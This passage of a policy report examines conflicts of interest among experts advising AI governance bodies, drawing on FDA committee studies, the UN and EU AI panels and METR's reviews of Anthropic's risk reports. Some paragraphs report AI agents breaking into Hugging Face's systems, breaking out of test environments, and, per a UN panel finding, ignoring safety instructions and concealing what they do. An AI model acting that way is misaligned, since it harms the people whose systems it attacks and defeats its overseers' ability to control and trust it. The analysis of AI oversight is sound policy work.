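Declarations of interests cover the present and the recent past, but a member may also hope for money later. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), published in the journal *Science*, examined industry payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs that it approved between 2008 and 2014. The data came from a public database started in 2013. Sixty-six of the doctors had received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of the drugs they voted on or from competing companies, and the other 41 had received none. Of the 66, 40 got more than $10,000 and seven got more than $1 million.

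The data do not establish that companies were rewarding the advisers who had helped them, which is how Axios described the payments. The FDA had approved all 28 drugs, so Piller could not compare these doctors with advisers on drugs it had not approved. Companies also want to hire the leading specialists in a disease, and the FDA wants the same people on its committees. Payments from a competitor are also hard to explain as a reward for approving another company's drug.

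The payments still matter, because advisers know that companies hire people they like, even if no one has promised them a job. A university researcher on an AI safety board may also hope to join a developer in two years, at several times her present salary. Section 208 would apply only once she began negotiating for the job. A government could ask members to agree not to take money from affected companies for a year after they leave the board. That would put off some good candidates, particularly academics whose laboratories depend on company grants, so it might be better to limit the restriction to personal income.

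### How people respond to disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, but in some experiments it made the advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 when their pay was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

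The researchers proposed that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected listeners to discount their advice, and because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations and found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a remedy. This is a good argument for having an outside expert answer the same question as an executive at the same meeting, instead of only disclosing the executive's shareholdings.

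Other experiments have found that disclosure can also make people feel pressured to follow an adviser's advice even when they trust the adviser less, perhaps because refusing it looks like an accusation. Board members who meet every month could easily feel this pressure. Once a colleague has declared her shares in a developer, voting against her proposal to relax a test may seem like calling her dishonest.

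These results do not hold everywhere. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses experiments in which feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harmful effects. Cain co-wrote the original study, so his reputation is at stake, but his objection to the more favourable experiments is serious. He and Banker argue that disclosure works best when laboratory experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An executive who plays down a risk may believe what she says, and her sincerity may persuade her colleagues.

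Exaggerated advice should be less of a problem on an AI board than in the coin experiment, because the board's members meet repeatedly and some of them can check a technical claim. A member who exaggerates may lose the others' respect, a risk that the strangers advising on a jar of coins did not face. But officials and the public read only the final report, so their position is much closer to that of the volunteers who received the advice.

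Disclosure may do more good before anyone gives advice, by discouraging people from accepting conflicts of interest. In some experiments, people often turned down a conflict when they knew they would have to disclose it. There is less sign of this at the FDA, which in January 2002 began requiring committee members to give more detail about their conflicts at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly all members complied, but the rate of conflicts hardly changed. The new rules did not require members to name the competing company involved, and the share of disclosures that named it fell from 54% to 1%. An AI board that wants to know which developer a member consults for should require the member to name it.

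Disclosure also depends on members' honesty. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members report and do not check it against other sources. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) adds that the agency has not told the public how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict, more than 13 years after a law required it to issue guidance on the subject.

### Influence without a payment

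A member can favour an industry without having a financial stake in it. Someone who has spent 20 years launching products is likely to notice the drawbacks of a delay sooner than the risks of a launch, and selling her shares will not change that. Similarly, Lurie and colleagues suggested that ties to any drug company reflect a general sympathy for the industry, though they could not test this.

The best-known study of industry influence on AI policy, the RAND-affiliated *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024), draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing the subjects that officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, nine its control of information, and seven the deference that people of high status receive. The interviews record what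 informed people had noticed or suspected, and cannot show how often the influence worked. They also predate PCAST's present membership and the 2026 accord between AI companies and the White House. The list is still useful because rules about members' shareholdings do almost nothing to limit most of these forms of influence.

An advisory board's agenda is especially easy to influence. Suppose a government asks how developers can test their models without delaying a release. The board could answer honestly and well without considering whether some releases should be delayed. An executive who suggested that question would have more influence than most of the members who voted on the answer, and she could then recuse herself from the vote, believing she had dealt with her conflict of interest. A member with such a conflict should therefore recuse herself from choosing the board's questions as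 well as from answering them.

Framing can have a similar effect after the board has chosen its subject. If members treat the control of AI models as a technical problem, they will naturally look for a technical standard, and the developers employ the people best placed to write one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

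In their own study, Tran and colleagues tested a different worry, that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI dockets, mostly proposed rules and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited. After adjusting for length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

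Companies do not seem to be overwhelming American officials with evidence, at least in public comments. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding covers what companies cited, not what officials believed. Tran and colleagues point out that the industry has other channels, such as lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A company may also know things from its own tests that it cannot cite or prefers not to publish. A seat on a board lets an executive mention them without putting them in writing. The board can reduce this advantage by asking for a document whenever a member's claim relies on the company's internal results.

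Advisers with no ties to AI companies can have conflicts of interest too. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), a researcher who studies the FDA's committees said that the agency's recent ad hoc panels had "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest" on topics the administration favours. A financial declaration would not reveal such conflicts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who could try to influence a regulator too. A government that seats such groups to balance the developers should expect them to argue for their own interests.

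### What strict rules cost

The main objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. Some evidence supports this. In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could give to conflicted committee members, and it removed the cap in 2012. Cooper and Golec found that the 2007 law sharply reduced committee members' average expertise and led to more votes for approval, the opposite of what critics of the drug industry would have expected. Perhaps members who knew less about a drug found it harder to challenge the company's case.

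This is the best evidence that excluding people with conflicts of interest can make advice worse, but it comes from one law, and the FDA and its applicants may have changed in other ways during the same years. Zuckerman points out in *FDA Panels* that an institute funded by Daniel Searle, a former head of a drug company, held a briefing focused on an earlier report by Golec. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, but it does not show that the analysis is wrong.

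Many people also blamed conflict rules for empty seats. At one point while the FDA was tightening its rules, around 30% of its more than 600 committee seats were vacant, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committee Vacancies Remain High As FDA Revs Up Search*. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports that the vacancy rate was as high as 24% during the 2012 fiscal year. By the end of the next year, after Congress had removed the cap, it had fallen to a record low of 14%.

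But vacancies later rose again without a cap, reaching 28% at the end of September 2024, according to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. The same document records 762 meeting invitations that year, of which 49 led to absences because of a possible conflict of interest and 264 to absences for other reasons. Conflicts therefore explain about one absence in six. The true share may be higher, since someone who expects to fail the conflict review may never apply, but busy schedules seem to keep more people away than the review does.

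The FDA received 300 nominations for nine seats on its new committee on digital health, a field that includes medical AI. After explaining its requirements, including those on conflicts of interest, the FDA judged 47 nominees qualified and willing to serve. That is about five candidates per seat, though being qualified to advise on AI in hospitals is a less demanding standard than having tested the most advanced models before release.

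Two federal vaccine advisory committees have reduced their members' conflicts of interest without shrinking. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) covers 185 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024. On the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the average share of members with a declared conflict fell from 43% to 5%. On the FDA's committee, it was 11% in 2000, reached 27% in the early years, and has stayed below 4% since 2010. Average attendance rose slightly on both. Most of the remaining conflicts on the CDC's committee involved research funding. Since 2016, consulting fees and stock ownership have each affected fewer than 1% of members on either committee. Kanter and colleagues did not measure expertise or votes, so the committees may have lost some knowledge even though attendance held up.

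These figures mattered because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told senators that 97% of the CDC committee's members had conflicts. When he dismissed the committee in June 2025, he cited 97% again, this time as the share of members with omissions on their forms. According to Think Global Health, the figure comes from an audit of forms that members of all the CDC's advisory bodies submitted in 2007. Kanter and colleagues could check the claim because members' conflicts were on the public record. Nobody could check such a claim about a board whose members file confidential forms, as PCAST's members probably would.

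Strict conflict-of-interest rules make it harder to find advisers in fields with few experts outside industry. According to GAO, the FDA's committee on cancer drugs had 57 recusals and 24 waivers out of 673 invitations from June 2018 to September 2024. The committees that review opioids had 15 recusals and one waiver out of 496 invitations over a slightly longer period. The FDA evidently finds it harder to do without conflicted specialists in cancer than in opioids, and AI safety is probably more like cancer in this respect.

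Recusal can leave a board without the one person it needs. No cardiologist took part in an FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The FDA could have found another cardiologist, but a government that needs someone who has tested a developer's newest model may find that everyone qualified has a tie to that developer. In that case, it would do better to publish a waiver for one person, or to question that person as a witness, than to relax the rules for the whole board.

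## The interests of experts outside the companies

A government that keeps executives off its board to avoid conflicts of interest will mostly appoint academics and nonprofit researchers, and many of them have interests too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined AI faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The figure is old, covers a few elite departments and counts a small fellowship the same as a large grant, so it is only a rough guide to the people governments appoint now.

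A more recent count comes from the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, which has short biographies of all 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Five work for large companies that build or sell AI: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Six more run or co-founded a company. These 11 are 28% of the panel and do not include the co-chair Maria Ressa, whose company is a news site. The biographies do not cover grants, shares or consulting fees, so the proportion of members with some financial tie is probably higher.

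*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that the European Commission could not hope to manage conflicts of interest on its panel because AI developers had spent years building up think tanks and capturing academia. If that is right, a government gains little by choosing professors over executives. But the interests grouped together in this argument differ greatly, and some are far smaller than an executive's.

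### Grants, shares and job prospects

A company grant usually pays for students and equipment and adds little to the professor's own income. It still gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because a laboratory that loses a third of its money has to let people go. Computing credits, which let researchers use a developer's models or a cloud company's machines for free, have a similar effect, because a group that studies large models may have no other way to afford the work. Credits are easier to overlook than cash. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free access and credits.

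Grants can also shape what a whole field knows. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that industry funding has skewed AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A board of honest professors could therefore know much more about making models more capable than about the harm they do. The government could fix this by appointing someone who studies AI's effects on society, but not by requiring declarations of interest.

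A professor who owns shares in an AI company has the same financial interest in it as any other shareholder. If she owns 10% of a start-up worth $200 million, she has $20 million at stake and probably cannot sell. If she also helps to run the company, she is an executive as well as an academic. Román Orús and Silvio Savarese, who both sit on the UN panel, could be counted as academics, but both also hold senior company posts. Orús, a physics professor, is a co-founder and the chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, which sells compressed AI models. Savarese is a professor at Stanford and the chief scientist of Salesforce.

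The prospect of a company job is harder to see, but a rough calculation suggests it can be worth a lot. Suppose a professor earns $200,000 a year and a developer would pay her $1 million. Four years there would bring her an extra $3.2 million. If she has a one-in-ten chance of an offer, and signing a harsh report would halve that chance, signing costs her $160,000 in expected pay. A harsh report could also raise her chance of an offer, since developers hire people who are good at finding faults. A researcher near retirement has much less to gain either way.

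### Funders and testers

AI safety research outside the companies depends heavily on a few philanthropists, and some of them have also put money into AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a major donor to AI safety groups and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which advised on much of his giving, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI was purely a nonprofit then, so the grant brought a board seat but no shares.

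A researcher who depends on such a donor's grants does not profit when Anthropic's shares rise, but she needs her grant renewed, so the donor's opinions probably affect her more than the donor's investments do. These donors mostly support people who think advanced AI is dangerous, which would push her towards stronger warnings. She might also hesitate to single out a company that her funder partly owns, or prefer rules that favour it over its rivals. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure. They matter more if several board members depend on the same donor, because those members may share a bias that nobody notices.

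Testers depend on AI developers for access, even if no money is involved. In a January debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a British minister credited close collaboration with AI companies for the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models. A nonprofit has less to bargain with than this government institute, and a developer that dislikes the nonprofit's report can let the next agreement lapse. For a group that exists to test unreleased models, losing access could be as serious as a fall in the share price is for an executive.

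Like the tester's nonprofit in the Northgate example, these groups would gain from mandatory outside testing. A board could reasonably trust a tester's account of what a test found but still get a second opinion on whether the government should require more tests.

Several members of the EU's scientific panel are in this position. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and Hjalmar Wijk works at METR. The European Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, but testers may not have to declare access agreements. Members must list research support their institution received, which should cover computing credits. However, an agreement that provides only early access involves no money and is held by the tester's employer.

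The Commission's page on the panel does not name any members it has kept off particular tasks. A reader who found a testing agreement with a developer in a member's declaration would still not know whether that member could vote on a warning about the developer. The Commission could add a line to the declaration with this information.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly established the UN panel in August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, when they are nominated and, if appointed, for as long as they serve. The resolution excludes UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI developers, whom the EU bars from its own panel. It requires the UN to publish donors' contributions but not members' declarations.

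More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's AI panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 whom the secretary-general had recommended. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States voted against because it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate. Ukraine abstained and raised a conflict of interest, objecting that Russia's nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Russian on the panel, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and settling differences.

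The members had to work out from scratch how to manage their own conflicts of interest, because governments had not agreed on detailed rules. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments widely agreed the panel should be independent of big technology companies. But they left the rules of procedure to the AI panel's own chairs. On the UN's climate panel, a plenary of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

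Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. A different design could have used their knowledge without giving them full seats. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and suggested letting each working group include up to three people with industry ties. Under that design, a Google DeepMind researcher could have helped with a chapter on AI in medicine without joining the committee in charge.

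The panel also needed money, because the resolution gave its secretariat no new budget and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. When a journalist asked how a UN that was running out of cash would support the panel, Secretary-General António Guterres said he was sure there would be many ways to fund it, according to a United Nations transcript. The panel's preliminary report in July listed its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder set up.

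A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) for not disclosing how much each donor gave, on what conditions, or what interests individual members had declared. They added that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They wanted the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal.

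Other scientific bodies differ in how much they publish about their members' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidential declarations are therefore not unusual, but they need a reviewer whom outsiders can trust. The critics also disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that their laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, the website that published the article, has received money from Omidyar.

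The United Nations' *FAQ* gives a brief public answer, citing members' disclosures and their service in a personal capacity, and adding that the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Critics may not have seen all the safeguards. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. But unpublished safeguards do little to reassure anyone outside the UN. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for panels run by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

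On 21 September the panel published its first assessment of an incident at a particular company. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

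Some members' employers had a stake in that verdict. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft owned about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025. The American committee on reactor safety names members who withdraw from a report, and the UN panel would have had good reason to do the same.

Four days later, Byline Times, a British news outlet, reported in a headline that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the outlet exposed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The summary beneath the headline describes these ties as close (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

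The headline does not establish that anyone's advice was biased. The only word it attributes to the UN is "conflicts", which could mean that the UN had found a serious problem or only that members had declared interests, as the resolution requires. "Funders" could include both a shareholder in Anthropic and someone who donated to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. The panel had just criticised OpenAI, which is some evidence that it was not protecting the company, although a funder who worries about AI risk might have welcomed the criticism.

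Published declarations would let outsiders check such claims for themselves, as researchers did with the vaccine committees.

In June, Ressa acknowledged to the General Assembly that members had felt the pull of governments and of a heavily industry-funded field, and said they had "held the line" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

### Public positions on AI risk

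Tucker and colleagues also thought the panel's July report gave too much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, and too little to the harm that existing systems do. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its subjects, though they did not doubt those members' integrity.

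The best known of these members is Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. The panel's mandate allows it to inform policy but not prescribe it, so Bengio was publicly making a recommendation that the panel itself may not make.

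A scientist's opinion becomes a conflict of interest when their reputation, speaking invitations or funding come to depend on it. Studying a danger and deciding it is serious is not itself a conflict, since that is what governments want scientists to do. Researchers who have spent years calling AI risk exaggerated have the same problem as those who have spent years warning about it. Bengio's record is partly reassuring, since he spent decades developing the technology before saying in 2023 that he had underestimated its risks. But he changed his mind before he became a leading advocate, and changing it again would be harder now.

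Recusal does not work for experts with strong views on AI risk, because they would have to withdraw from nearly all of the board's work. It works better to appoint experts who have publicly disagreed with each other and to require them to give reasons that the rest of the board can check.

### One expert with several roles

Bengio is also the clearest example of one person with overlapping duties. Britain commissioned him to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries. He sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund for safety research run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Kahl, who listed these roles in November 2026, stressed that he was questioning the institutions and not accusing Bengio of anything.

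Two of the roles involved public money. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition. The government needed researchers who answered to the report's chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment had been done.

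The Alignment Project then funded work at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded and co-leads. In October 2026 another question in the Lords covered the size of the grant, the advisory board's part in funding decisions, and its members' declared interests. The government answered that LawZero would get up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". According to Kahl, the government did not address the part about declarations and recusals.

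The official answer resolves the most obvious worry, that Bengio helped to choose his own project, but it does not rule out that the board influenced what kinds of research the fund would support. The fund published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so members could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted them beforehand. There is little sign that anyone designed the fund around LawZero. The fund had £27 million and supported 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. LawZero's grant was larger than average but a small part of the total.

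Overlapping roles also make expert agreement look stronger than it is. A minister who reads the International AI Safety Report, a UN brief and an opinion from the EU panel may think that three independent groups have reached the same conclusion. Many other people worked on each document, so their agreement reflects more than one man's opinion, but the minister should give it somewhat less weight than if the groups had no senior member in common.

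Finding time for several boards is also hard. Bengio told the General Assembly that most members of the UN panel had two or three panel meetings a week.

Other members have more than one role too. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind served on France's committee on generative AI before joining the UN panel, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Governments want people who have advised governments before, so they keep appointing the same ones. A government appointing such a person should ask for a list of their other advisory roles and identify which are relevant to the questions it wants advice on.

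### How these interests compare with an executive's

A board member's interest matters to the board's advice only if the advice could affect that interest. Suppose a board is considering a strict testing rule that would lower the value of AI companies by 5%. A chief executive with $40 million of shares would lose $2 million. The table compares this executive with some invented outsiders.

| Outsider's interest | Example | What supporting the rule might cost | Comparable to the executive's? |
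|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI start-up | $20 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A few listed shares | $30,000 | $1,500 | No |
| Hope of a company job | A one-in-ten chance of an extra $3.2 million | $160,000 if the chance halves | Smaller, but substantial |
| Company grant | $600,000 for a laboratory | Perhaps the next grant, but little personal income | Not in personal wealth |
| Foundation grant | Two years' salary of $150,000 | Perhaps the job, if the funder objects | Not in money, though the person may care as much |
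| Testing agreement | Early access to one developer's models | Perhaps the access, but the rule might bring more work | Not for the tester, but possibly for the organisation |
| Public position on AI risk | Ten years of books and speeches | Reputation, if it contradicts the position | Cannot be measured in money |

Only the start-up founder has a financial interest comparable in size to the executive's, and a government should treat the two alike. The other comparisons are less certain because people value money differently. A researcher whose salary depends on a single grant might worry more about losing $150,000 than the executive does about losing $2 million.

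Outside experts have differing interests, whereas executives mostly share a reason to oppose strict rules. A professor with a company grant has a reason to be lenient, a tester to want more testing, and a researcher with a safety-minded donor to emphasise risks. On a board that includes all three, these biases may partly offset one another. A board would lose this advantage if all its outside experts came from the same few safety organisations, even if none of them owned shares in AI companies.

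## Access to information, publication and protection from dismissal

Outside experts with different biases can still all be wrong if they have read only what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The company was less certain in a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible.

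The public version was not false, but even a board of excellent scientists who relied on it would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was. The nonprofit METR knew about the uncertainty because Anthropic had let it read the private version. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

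### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026, with varying access. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose sample was too small, and had counted one missing answer as negative. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Reviewers therefore do not need inside access for every judgement.

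A review in October covered misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

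METR had much more information for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

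Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

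Readers can check only part of the evidence. The public part centres on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

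Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want methods for speeding it up to spread. A company protecting its trade secrets would also give this reason, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

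The October reviewers saw one document and could publish everything they wrote about it. The November team saw far more, but had to ask readers to trust its judgement on the most important points. A government board with good access would have to do the same.

### What this means for a board without executives

METR's work weakens the argument that a government has to appoint executives to an advisory board to learn what companies know. Executives from Google or Meta could not have told a board what METR found out about Anthropic, and an Anthropic executive would have had the same reasons as the company to keep most of it confidential.

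Seating executives on a board might even make a company share less. If Anthropic redacts its research data to keep it from other developers, it is unlikely to give that data to a council whose members include Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin. A board without executives can promise a company that its rivals won't read what it shares.

But METR got its information because Anthropic agreed to provide it. The company could turn down individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, which a safety board would very much want to know. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A board that depends on companies' goodwill for access would have the same worry, so the government should put the terms of access in writing before the board starts work,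 including what happens if a company withdraws something it had promised.

Using access also takes time. METR's team worked the equivalent of about 28 full-time weeks on one main question about one company. Twelve board members each giving a day a month would supply about 29 weeks of work a year. A part-time board therefore cannot do this kind of investigation itself, and would do better to commission evaluators and question them closely.

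Evaluators need vetting as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. According to a TechCrunch report cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If no second team can repeat a test, the board has to rely on the first team's account of the result.

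A board could copy a term from METR's agreement with Anthropic that let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The public would then know how much it had to accept without seeing the evidence. A few board members could also read the unredacted version under a duty of confidentiality. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports a subpoena to obtain it.

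### How the EU panel gets information

The EU has given its scientific panel a way to get company information without relying on the company's goodwill. Suppose some members want to know how often one developer's unreleased AI agents have broken out of their test environments. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, they need a rapporteur, the member who leads a task. The Commission appoints the rapporteur and usually two contributors, after consulting the panel's chair. The rapporteur writes a request showing that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. At least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) must authorise the request.

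The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the developer's trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer. METR could not threaten a comparable penalty when Anthropic dropped the check on computing power.

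The procedure has weak points. The two weeks start only when the request is complete, and the Office can ask for more details before it decides. Members also have to justify a request for records they have never seen, which is easier for those who have worked at a developer and know what records it keeps. The biggest limitation is that only the rapporteur and the contributors may see what the developer sends, and only for a limited time. If three members have access, the other 57 have to vote on the panel's advice without having read the evidence.

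A formal alert, which can warn of a concrete risk or report that a model belongs in the legal category for systemic risk, needs broader support. It requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60, so a member who misses an ordinary vote in effect votes against. Members can prepare an alert without waiting for officials to ask. But under the regulation, rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so their work on an unrequested alert would be unpaid.

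The Office again has two weeks to respond to a complete alert, and it can act on the alert or close it. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons for refusing a request for information but not for closing an alert, even though ignoring a warning from most of the panel is the more serious decision.

The panel's work also depends on its secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide. The secretariat gives members administrative help, but it also proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them. The officials who receive the panel's warnings therefore have some control over how the panel works.

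As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had used either power. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that such incidents had become the first test of how the EU would enforce its rules. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission can question developers without a request from the panel, so the timing alone does not show that the panel prompted the questioning.

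The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A week earlier, the panel's chair and vice-chair took part in an Advisory Forum meeting. Uuk reports that the AI Office also briefed the forum on incidents and the automation of AI research. If the panel's leaders keep attending, they may hear companies' claims about costs and delays directly rather than through officials.

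### Open meetings, dissent and replies

American law is stricter about open meetings than the EU regulation. A federal advisory committee must normally announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend and keep detailed minutes. Officials can close sessions on classified information or trade secrets. These rules do not normally apply to subcommittees that report to the full committee, and subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, so the public might see members approve the report on AI risk without seeing them debate it.

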